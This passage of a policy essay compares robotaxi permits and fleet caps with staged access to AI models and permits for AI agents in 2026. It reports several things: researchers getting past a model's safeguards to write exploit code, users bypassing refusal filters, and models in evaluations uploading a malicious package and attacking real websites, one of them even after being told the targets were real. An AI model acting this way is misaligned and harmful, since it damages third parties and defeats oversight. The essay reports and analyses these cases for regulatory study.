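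That delay is consistent with protecting home companies, but Tesla was also waiting in Europe, where wider approval depended on a European Union vote due on 15 December. Reuters has also reported that Tesla exaggerated its safety statistics while trying to persuade European regulators. That alone could have led a cautious regulator to take its time. The case also involves a foreign carmaker whose software needs a supervising driver, so it doesn't show how China would treat a foreign robotaxi company. The Wire China reports that American and Chinese robotaxi companies can't operate in each other's home markets.

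### The American ban on Chinese software

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department finalised its ban on Chinese and Russian driving software and systems that connect cars to the outside world. The software ban applies from model year 2027 and the ban on connection hardware from model year 2030. Manufacturers with close enough ties to China can't sell new cars with these systems in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build the cars there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025). The ban therefore has the same effect on Chinese robotaxi companies as a fleet cap of zero.

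The department's main reasons are that a hostile government could collect data from the cars or manipulate them remotely. Wuhan's outage suggests the second danger is real, since about 100 stopped cars were enough to block main roads. But in the same announcement, Lael Brainard, then director of the National Economic Council, gave an economic reason, warning that "China is trying to dominate the future of the auto industry".

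Congress has put more weight on industry. The Connected Vehicle Security Act would write the ban into law and extend it to vehicles linked to China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), John Moolenaar, a sponsor, promised that the bill would "protect the future of American manufacturing" before he mentioned data collection. House and Senate sponsors announced a deal on the bill in early December 2026. The House was due to vote the following week, and the ban would last at least 15 years, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*.

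An earlier dispute over the bill helps separate the two purposes. The version before the Senate in September would have barred cars from any company with more than 15% Chinese ownership. *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections* (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz has nearly 20%, all of it passive. A passive shareholder has little control over a car's software, so an ownership limit is a poor test of security. Supporters could reply that a simple threshold is easier to enforce than an inspection of every supplier's code. The Commerce Department's rule does allow a form of inspection, because a company can apply for a specific authorisation to do something the rule otherwise bans.

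The ban protects American robotaxi companies from cheaper competitors. Pony.ai's newest robotaxi costs 70% less than its previous model. But Waymo, which has the largest American fleet, gets its next-generation cars from the Chinese brand Zeekr, so a wider ban could slow that fleet's growth unless Congress exempts such vehicles.

### Rivalry as a reason for looser limits

American officials have also used competition with China to argue for fewer limits at home. When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented a new federal framework for driverless vehicles in April 2025, he said "we're in a race with China to out-innovate". The framework let American-built cars use a faster exemption programme previously open only to imports, and it cut back crash reporting, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle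 Framework* (2025). The department kept the reporting order and said the cuts removed duplication. Even so, officials who want to base the pace of expansion on safety results need more crash data as fleets grow.

The Heritage Foundation's *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* makes a similar argument and claims that China is moving faster towards a policy that favours driverless cars. China's record is more mixed. Huang (2026) reports in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* that in July 2026, American regulators were considering whether to drop the steering-wheel requirement while China was moving a mandatory safety standard towards approval. China had also just ended a three-month permit freeze.

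Competition can still be a good reason to move quickly. The two countries' companies compete in London and the Gulf, where a company with a large home fleet has the advantage of more driving data and lower costs. But loosening a limit helps only if it was holding a company back. The ten-month wait for a federal exemption held Zoox back, but the cap on exempted cars has not yet held any company back.

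### Did limits loosen because of safety evidence?

| Decision | What officials had or cited | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai's first test licences, 2018 | rules published the same day | competition |
| Beijing removes the last supervisor, 2023 | three months of tests with empty cars | safety, but no crash figures |
| US federal framework, 2025 | a race with China | competition |
| Shenzhen's draft rules, 2025 | other cities' progress | competition |
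| China resumes permits, 2026 | a national review with no published findings | unclear |
| California expands Waymo's area, 2026 | a revised passenger safety plan | safety |

Safety evidence and competition can both affect the same decision. A rival city's announcement may prompt officials to consider a permit, and they may then base their decision on the accident record. Shenzhen's transport bureau cited rival cities but still kept mileage requirements and a small first batch.

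If cities are responding to competition, a city should loosen its limits soon after a rival does, even if its own fleet has driven little since the last decision. If they are responding to safety evidence, a city should sometimes refuse to loosen its limits after a rival has, and sometimes loosen them first because its own results are good. Close timing alone proves little. Pony.ai, for example, received driverless permits in Beijing and Guangzhou in the same month of 2023, but it may have applied to both cities when its software was ready.

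Shanghai's timing does not clearly fit either explanation. Pony.ai won approval for driverless commercial service in Beijing in August 2023, in Guangzhou's Nansha district that December and in Shenzhen's Bao'an district in January 2024. Shanghai did not issue its first demonstration operation permits until July 2025, so it was not rushing to match its rivals. It may have been cautious because the service would run in crowded business districts, or it may have been waiting for its home company, SAIC, which was approved in the same round. The delay alone does not show which, since either motive could have caused it.

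### Records that could settle it

To test whether permits served industrial policy, researchers would need cities to publish the date of every application and decision, including refusals and withdrawals. For example, Shanghai may have made Pony.ai wait for SAIC. That is a serious possibility if Pony.ai applied in early 2024 and SAIC applied a year later, but not if both applied in spring 2025.

They would also have to publish the figures each applicant submitted on kilometres driven with and without an operator, crashes by severity, and how often staff had to intervene. Researchers could then check whether home companies got permits with weaker records than outsiders. Thirteen companies held demonstration operation licences in Shanghai at the end of 2025. A sample that small would reveal only a large difference, so several cities would need to report in the same format.

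A third set of records would cover money and ownership, such as a city's investments in an applicant, promises to build a factory, and robotaxi companies' terms with their taxi partners. A city could publish the commercially sensitive records after a delay of a year or two.

California already does part of this, since the CPUC's letters on Waymo's expansions give the filing and approval dates and describe the objections. For the ban on Chinese software, the Commerce Department could publish a list of the companies that asked for a specific authorisation, with the reasons for each answer. If the department refused a company that had removed every Chinese connection system and moved its data to American servers, security would be a weak explanation.

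## Could permits and quotas pace AI agents?

An AI agent is a general AI model that carries out tasks through software tools, such as a web browser or a company's accounts, with little supervision. The United States, the European Union and China do not license agents the way California licenses robotaxis. But in 2026, AI companies and the American government began to give access to the strongest models in stages, and some of their methods closely resemble robotaxi permits. Similar permits could probably pace agents that a company runs on its own servers, or that need access from a bank or another gatekeeper. They would be much less effective against attackers and for models that anyone can download.

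### Staged access in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They could then repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more organisations in June.

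On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners. Three days later, Anthropic took both offline.

The reason was a government order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order required it to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order was formally an export control and did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check its customers'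 nationality in real time.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government's letter contained no evidence to compare it with.

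The department restored access in steps. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or if circumstances change.

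The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began by offering the model to around 20 companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving customers one at a time (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but it may not have felt voluntary, since the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier.

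| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| June | Claude Mythos Preview | about 150 more invited | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | the public, with safeguards | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | no customers | Commerce Department, for foreign nationals |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | a small approved group | Commerce Department |
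| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | around 20 companies | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | the public again | Anthropic, after the controls ended |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | the public | OpenAI |

These stages were short. The public waited nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and 13 days for GPT-5.6. The last step was also very large. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people when the order arrived, three days after launch. By contrast, Beijing's first permits let robotaxi companies expand from 14 cars to 20 in a year.

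In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### What the law requires so far

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. The order states that nothing in the section creating the scheme authorises mandatory licences or permits. Ten days later, the Commerce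 Department used export controls to get a similar result without a permit system.

In August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models under the voluntary scheme, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass. Similarly, China's 2026 freeze ended after a review that officials never published. Forlini suggests that the White House's secrecy may weaken public confidence in the vetting, especially since OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July.

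Two later proposals would go further on paper. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Later that month, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

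The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the most powerful general-purpose AI models without requiring approval before release. Companies whose models pass a threshold of training computation have to notify the European Commission, test the models for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses. The Act does not limit how many people may use a model or how many copies may run.

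The Act comes closer to a robotaxi test permit in its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A company that wants to test such a system on real people before selling it needs a national authority to approve its plan. The trial can last six months and may be extended by six more. Authorities could apply the same procedure to many agents, but only for uses on the high-risk list.

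China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with regulators before a company opens a service that could influence public opinion. Like a licence, the rules control which companies may launch, but they don't cap what a company does afterwards. Under its AI Plus initiative, China also aims for 70% AI adoption in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, Scanlon reports, while telling officials to assess the risks to employment. Shanghai's robotaxi officials are in a similar position.

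### Service zones and human approval

A robotaxi's service zone is an area on a map, and the equivalent for an agent is a list of the tools, accounts and websites it may use, or of the subjects it may help with. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so they show how a zone can work without changing the underlying model. When a Fable 5 user asks for help with something that looks like hacking, a smaller AI system blocks the request and passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately made this filter broader than necessary, so it also blocks many harmless requests.

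A passenger can't talk a robotaxi into leaving its zone, but a user can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by wording a request the right way. Anthropic suspects that no company can completely prevent this today, and thinks it likely that someone will eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A limit that depends on the model refusing can therefore discourage misuse but may not prevent all of it.

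Limits outside the model are firmer. An agent without the password to a payroll system can't change anyone's wages, however cleverly a user words the request. But these limits work only if someone sets them up correctly. In several Anthropic evaluations, a configuration mistake connected Claude to the real internet when it was supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

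The models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation doesn't fully excuse their actions. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The company has since added a filter that checks for attempts to leave a test environment. The filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In robotaxi terms, it combines a zone limit with a very fast safety operator.

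The requirement for a human safety operator is harder to apply to agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest, the user is an operator who directs the agent. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver whom the agent asks only at certain points, and finally an observer. The paper treats the level as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. It also proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may work in a given setting. Beijing did something similar when it moved the supervisor out of the car in stages.

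Agents can act too fast for a person to check every action. If an agent takes 500 actions in an hour and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, checking takes 83 minutes. People who have that much to check start approving actions without reading them. The Uber operator in Tempe had far less to check and was still looking at a phone. A permit would have to require human approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting records. It could also limit how many agents one person supervises, as China's transport ministry does with remote assistants.

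### What would a fleet cap count?

The stages of 2026 counted organisations, which is a poor measure of how much work the models did. GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" mode that splits a task among several sub-agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). One customer can therefore run many agents, and 20 large companies may run more agents than thousands of small companies. A cap on robotaxis also limits rides, because each car can complete only so many a day. At the 33 orders a day that WeRide's busiest car completed, 100 cars can give at most about 3,300 rides, while a cap of 100 customers sets no comparable limit on the work agents do.

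A cap on instances (copies running at the same time) would be better, but a company could give each copy more to do or dispute whether a sub-agent counts as a copy. Computing is harder to redefine, and companies already meter it for billing. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens (words or parts of words) and committed $100 million in usage credits to the project. Those credits would buy 800 billion tokens if spent only on output. An authority could also set a ceiling in tokens.

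Even so, agents could do more work with the same amount of computing every year as models improved, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit on computing to hold the amount of work constant. They could avoid this by capping what an agent does, such as how much money it moves or how many requests it sends to a hospital's booking system. Such a cap would also address crowding, because many agents using the same website can overload it, just as robotaxis obstruct a city more when many of them are on the same streets.

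### Gates before release and powers to stop

California lets a robotaxi company move to the next stage only if its cars have driven well enough. The American scheme for AI instead gives extra scrutiny to models that perform better at hacking. That makes sense for misuse, because a stronger hacking tool is more dangerous if the wrong people use it. But a model's hacking ability doesn't show whether an agent will book the right flight or follow its instructions.

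A trial with trusted partners is also a weak test of misuse. Ten robotaxis in Beijing met the same sorts of pedestrians and drivers as a thousand would have, but fifty carefully chosen organisations don't include the criminals who will try to misuse a model after release. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and other testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, but the dispute over a bypass still began within three days of launch. Partner trials do reveal ordinary mistakes, and they give defenders time.

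A safety case could cover more than a hacking score if the company states a narrow use. A company can use evidence about invoices to argue that an agent is safe for paying small businesses' invoices, but a claim that an agent is safe for general use covers tasks nobody has thought of yet. California requires a modified permit when a robotaxi company changes its days of operation, whereas a general agent's operating domain would change whenever a user connected it to a new program.

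Robotaxi law also applies earlier than the American scheme for AI, which covers models that are about to leave the company. In California a company needs a permit before it tests a car on public roads, even with a safety operator at the wheel. Anthropic's models attacked real websites during evaluations, which a release permit would not have covered. A permit to test agents with a live internet connection would have covered those evaluations, and an inspector who checked the connection might have caught Anthropic's configuration mistake.

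Suspension works better for hosted agents than for almost any vehicle, because no one has to retrieve stranded cars from the road. Anthropic removed access for all customers after one letter, whereas the Texas procedure for stopping a robotaxi company is much slower. The June order was less precise, though, because it targeted foreign nationals but cut off everyone. It also applied to only one company, although Anthropic said competitors' models could do the same thing. The order therefore left the ability available elsewhere even if it was dangerous, and achieved little beyond a better filter if it wasn't.

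Anthropic did not object to such a power in principle. It wants Congress to let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. It also proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, based on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. A bypass that unlocks nothing beyond what other models offer would score low on the first measure, which would give regulators a stated reason to leave the model running.

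### An agent that pays bills

A permit is easier to judge when it covers a specific task. Suppose a company wants to offer an agent that reads and pays small businesses' invoices. The financial regulator issues the permit, and the banks enforce it because they control the accounts. The figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Customers | Condition for the next stage |
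|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | prepares payments that people then make | 50 | rejects all of 300 fake invoices from the regulator's testers |
| Approval | pays after a person approves each payment | 250 | complete records for 20,000 payments |
| Limited | pays up to $200 without approval | 250 | at most 4 wrongful payments in 100,000 |
| Wide | pays up to $2,000 without approval | 5,000 | losses below $1 per $10,000 paid |

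The exposure measure is the number and value of payments the agent makes without approval. The regulator needs both, because an agent might handle thousands of small bills correctly and fail on the few large ones. A payment is wrongful if it goes to the wrong recipient, is for the wrong amount or pays a bill twice.

The harm limit in the limited stage is one wrongful payment in 10,000. During the draft stage, the regulator can check whether that is reasonable by counting the mistakes that people make with the same invoices. By the rule for clean records, 30,000 payments without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the limit. But an agent with half the permitted error rate would have only a 22% chance of making that many payments without a mistake.

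A longer test that tolerates a few mistakes is fairer. For example, the regulator could pass agents that make four or fewer wrongful payments in 100,000. An agent exactly at the limit makes ten on average and has only a 3% chance of passing. An agent with a fifth of that error rate passes 95% of the time, but one with half of it passes only 44% of the time. The regulator might therefore let a company that narrowly fails run the stage again on new payments.

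If each business pays 20 bills a day, 250 businesses produce 100,000 payments in 20 days. Ten robotaxis would need 550 years to drive enough miles to support a comparable claim about deaths. The test is also cheap. An agent that made wrongful payments at ten times the limit would make about 100 of them, which at $200 each would cost at most $20,000. The regulator could require the company to deposit that sum in advance.

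The slowest part is waiting for mistakes to surface. A business may not notice a wrong payment until it goes through its accounts or a supplier complains, so the regulator might wait another 60 days before counting them. That wait takes up nearly all of the wide stage, because 5,000 businesses make 100,000 payments in a single day. If the regulator paced the agent by volume alone, it would approve each stage before the mistakes had surfaced.

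The customer cap limits losses from common-mode failures. If a bad update misdirects every payment, 250 businesses would lose up to $100,000 an hour, assuming a ten-hour day, and a million businesses would lose up to $400 million. In the wide stage, the figure is $20 million an hour, which is too much to rely on a person who might be unavailable to stop the payments. The permit could therefore include an hourly ceiling on total unapproved payments, which the banks would apply automatically.

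The stop rule should be just as mechanical. The banks withdraw the agent's authority to pay if it makes a fifth wrongful payment in the limited stage, if three wrongful payments in one day have the same cause, or if it tries to use an account outside its list. A person then has to handle each bill. Stopping one customer's agent is safe, but stopping thousands at once can cause trouble, as with the cars that stopped in Wuhan, so each business has to name someone who can take over. At two minutes a bill, that person would have 40 minutes of work a day.

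None of these error rates covers fraud, because a record of 100,000 honest invoices doesn't show how often the agent would pay a fake one. Someone who discovers a fake invoice that fools the agent can send it to all 250 customers the same morning and collect $50,000. A cap of $1,000 a day on what any new recipient can get from all customers combined would limit the fraudster to $1,000 a day per bank account. The 300 fake invoices in the draft stage also help, but only against tricks the testers thought of.

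An update to the model raises the same problem as new software in a robotaxi. The company could repeat the limited stage for each new version, running it for 250 of its 5,000 business customers with the $200 limit while the rest stay on the old version. But the full test takes about 80 days, so a company that updates its model every month would replace each version before its test ended. The regulator would have to accept a shorter comparison between the two versions, at least for small changes.

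### Where the comparison breaks down

The payments example works partly because everyone can count payments. General agents have no unit equivalent to a robotaxi's miles. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find the models that had reached the open internet, but that number is a poor measure of exposure. A transcript can contain one question or a day's work, and in most of these the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system. The useful denominator would be the number of runs in which it could have done so. Agents that write software, answer customers or order supplies would each need their own measure.

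AI agents can also be copied much faster than robotaxis can be built. Waymo needs billions of dollars and more than a year to add 16,000 cars, while a company with spare servers can start 16,000 more agents in an afternoon. Large legal caps have hardly affected robotaxis, because limits on manufacturing and funding have kept fleets below them. A cap on agents might be the only thing slowing their supply, so it could bind from the first day, and it would matter much more whether officials had chosen a sensible number.

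Borders also affect robotaxis and AI agents differently. When China froze robotaxi permits, Pony.ai's cars abroad kept running, whereas the American order in June cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere. Some European lawmakers described this as a "kill switch". City officials also know which robotaxis are on their streets, but an agent on a server in one country can fill in forms on a website in another, and the second country's government may not know that an agent did it or whose agent it was.

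Most of these tools do not work on downloaded models. Anyone with the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and enough computing can run as many copies as they like, remove the safeguards and ignore a recall. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot publishes Kimi models for download, and an order to an American company does not affect those copies.

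Permits can still work if they control access to services instead of the agents themselves. A business that uses a downloaded model to pay its bills needs a bank account, and the bank can require a permit regardless of the model. The same goes for filing court documents or prescribing medicine. This covers people who want to stay within the law, but a criminal can attack websites with a downloaded agent without anyone's permission, so website owners have to rely on better security.

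### The case that permits are unnecessary

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, people still have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work. In one of their examples, driverless car companies need experience on real roads to improve their cars, but can gather it only as fast as safety allows. If most risky uses of AI are like this, they will spread slowly even without a quota.

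The robotaxi record partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Waymo chose to introduce its service in stages in Arizona, where the law required almost nothing, and Tesla kept observers in its cars for seven months in Texas. But Uber also tested in Arizona, so carelessly that one of its cars killed someone. The restraint Narayanan and Kapoor describe depends on the company suffering the consequences of failure, and a company whose agent floods a public office with mistaken forms may suffer very few.

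They also object to policies that limit who can build or hold powerful models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies and leave society fragile once a model gets out. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents. This is a serious objection to licensing models, as Kimi K2.7 illustrates. It is much weaker against permits for particular uses, because banks, hospitals and airlines already work under such rules. Restricting access can also support resilience, as when Project Glasswing held a model back so that defenders could repair software first.

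Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the American road-safety agency, draws less comforting lessons in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She argues that replacing a driver moves human error from the road into the software. Failures are hard to predict, and the systems handle uncertainty badly and need maintenance for as long as they run. Companies also have to consider wider effects, such as what happens to traffic when cars lose their connection. Her points favour continuing supervision over a single test before release. A permanent permit, like the one in Texas, would not catch faults introduced by later updates.

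### Incumbents and rivals

Permits can entrench large companies, as taxi medallions did for their owners. The first organisations with access to Mythos Preview included some of the richest companies in the world, and start-ups selling security software had to compete with them for nine weeks without it. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its own restricted launch, arguing that government approval keeps the best tools from developers and cyber defenders and should not become the default (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). Secret criteria add to small companies' disadvantage, because they can't prepare for a test they haven't seen.

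The regulator could avoid some of the damage. In the payments example, it could let any company run the first two stages without a permit, since a person still makes or approves every payment. A newcomer could then collect its evidence cheaply. The regulator could also publish the conditions and give every company that meets them the same limits. Dividing a fixed quota among the first to apply would instead protect the incumbents for as long as the quota lasted.

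The other common objection is that a country that releases AI agents in stages will fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic warned in June that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt. That would be a real loss, but a stage of known length would do less harm. If a rival is three months behind, a 30-day review uses up a third of the lead in public products. The company can still train its next model and use the current one internally during those 30 days, so its research lead need not shrink. For the same reason, a release permit is a poor way to slow AI development.

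The objection also assumes that the rival won't slow AI down itself. Scanlon argues that China's government may slow the spread of AI because it fears unemployment and protest, as it slowed Baidu's robotaxis in 2024. An American regulator might therefore skip a stage to keep up with China just as China was about to slow down.
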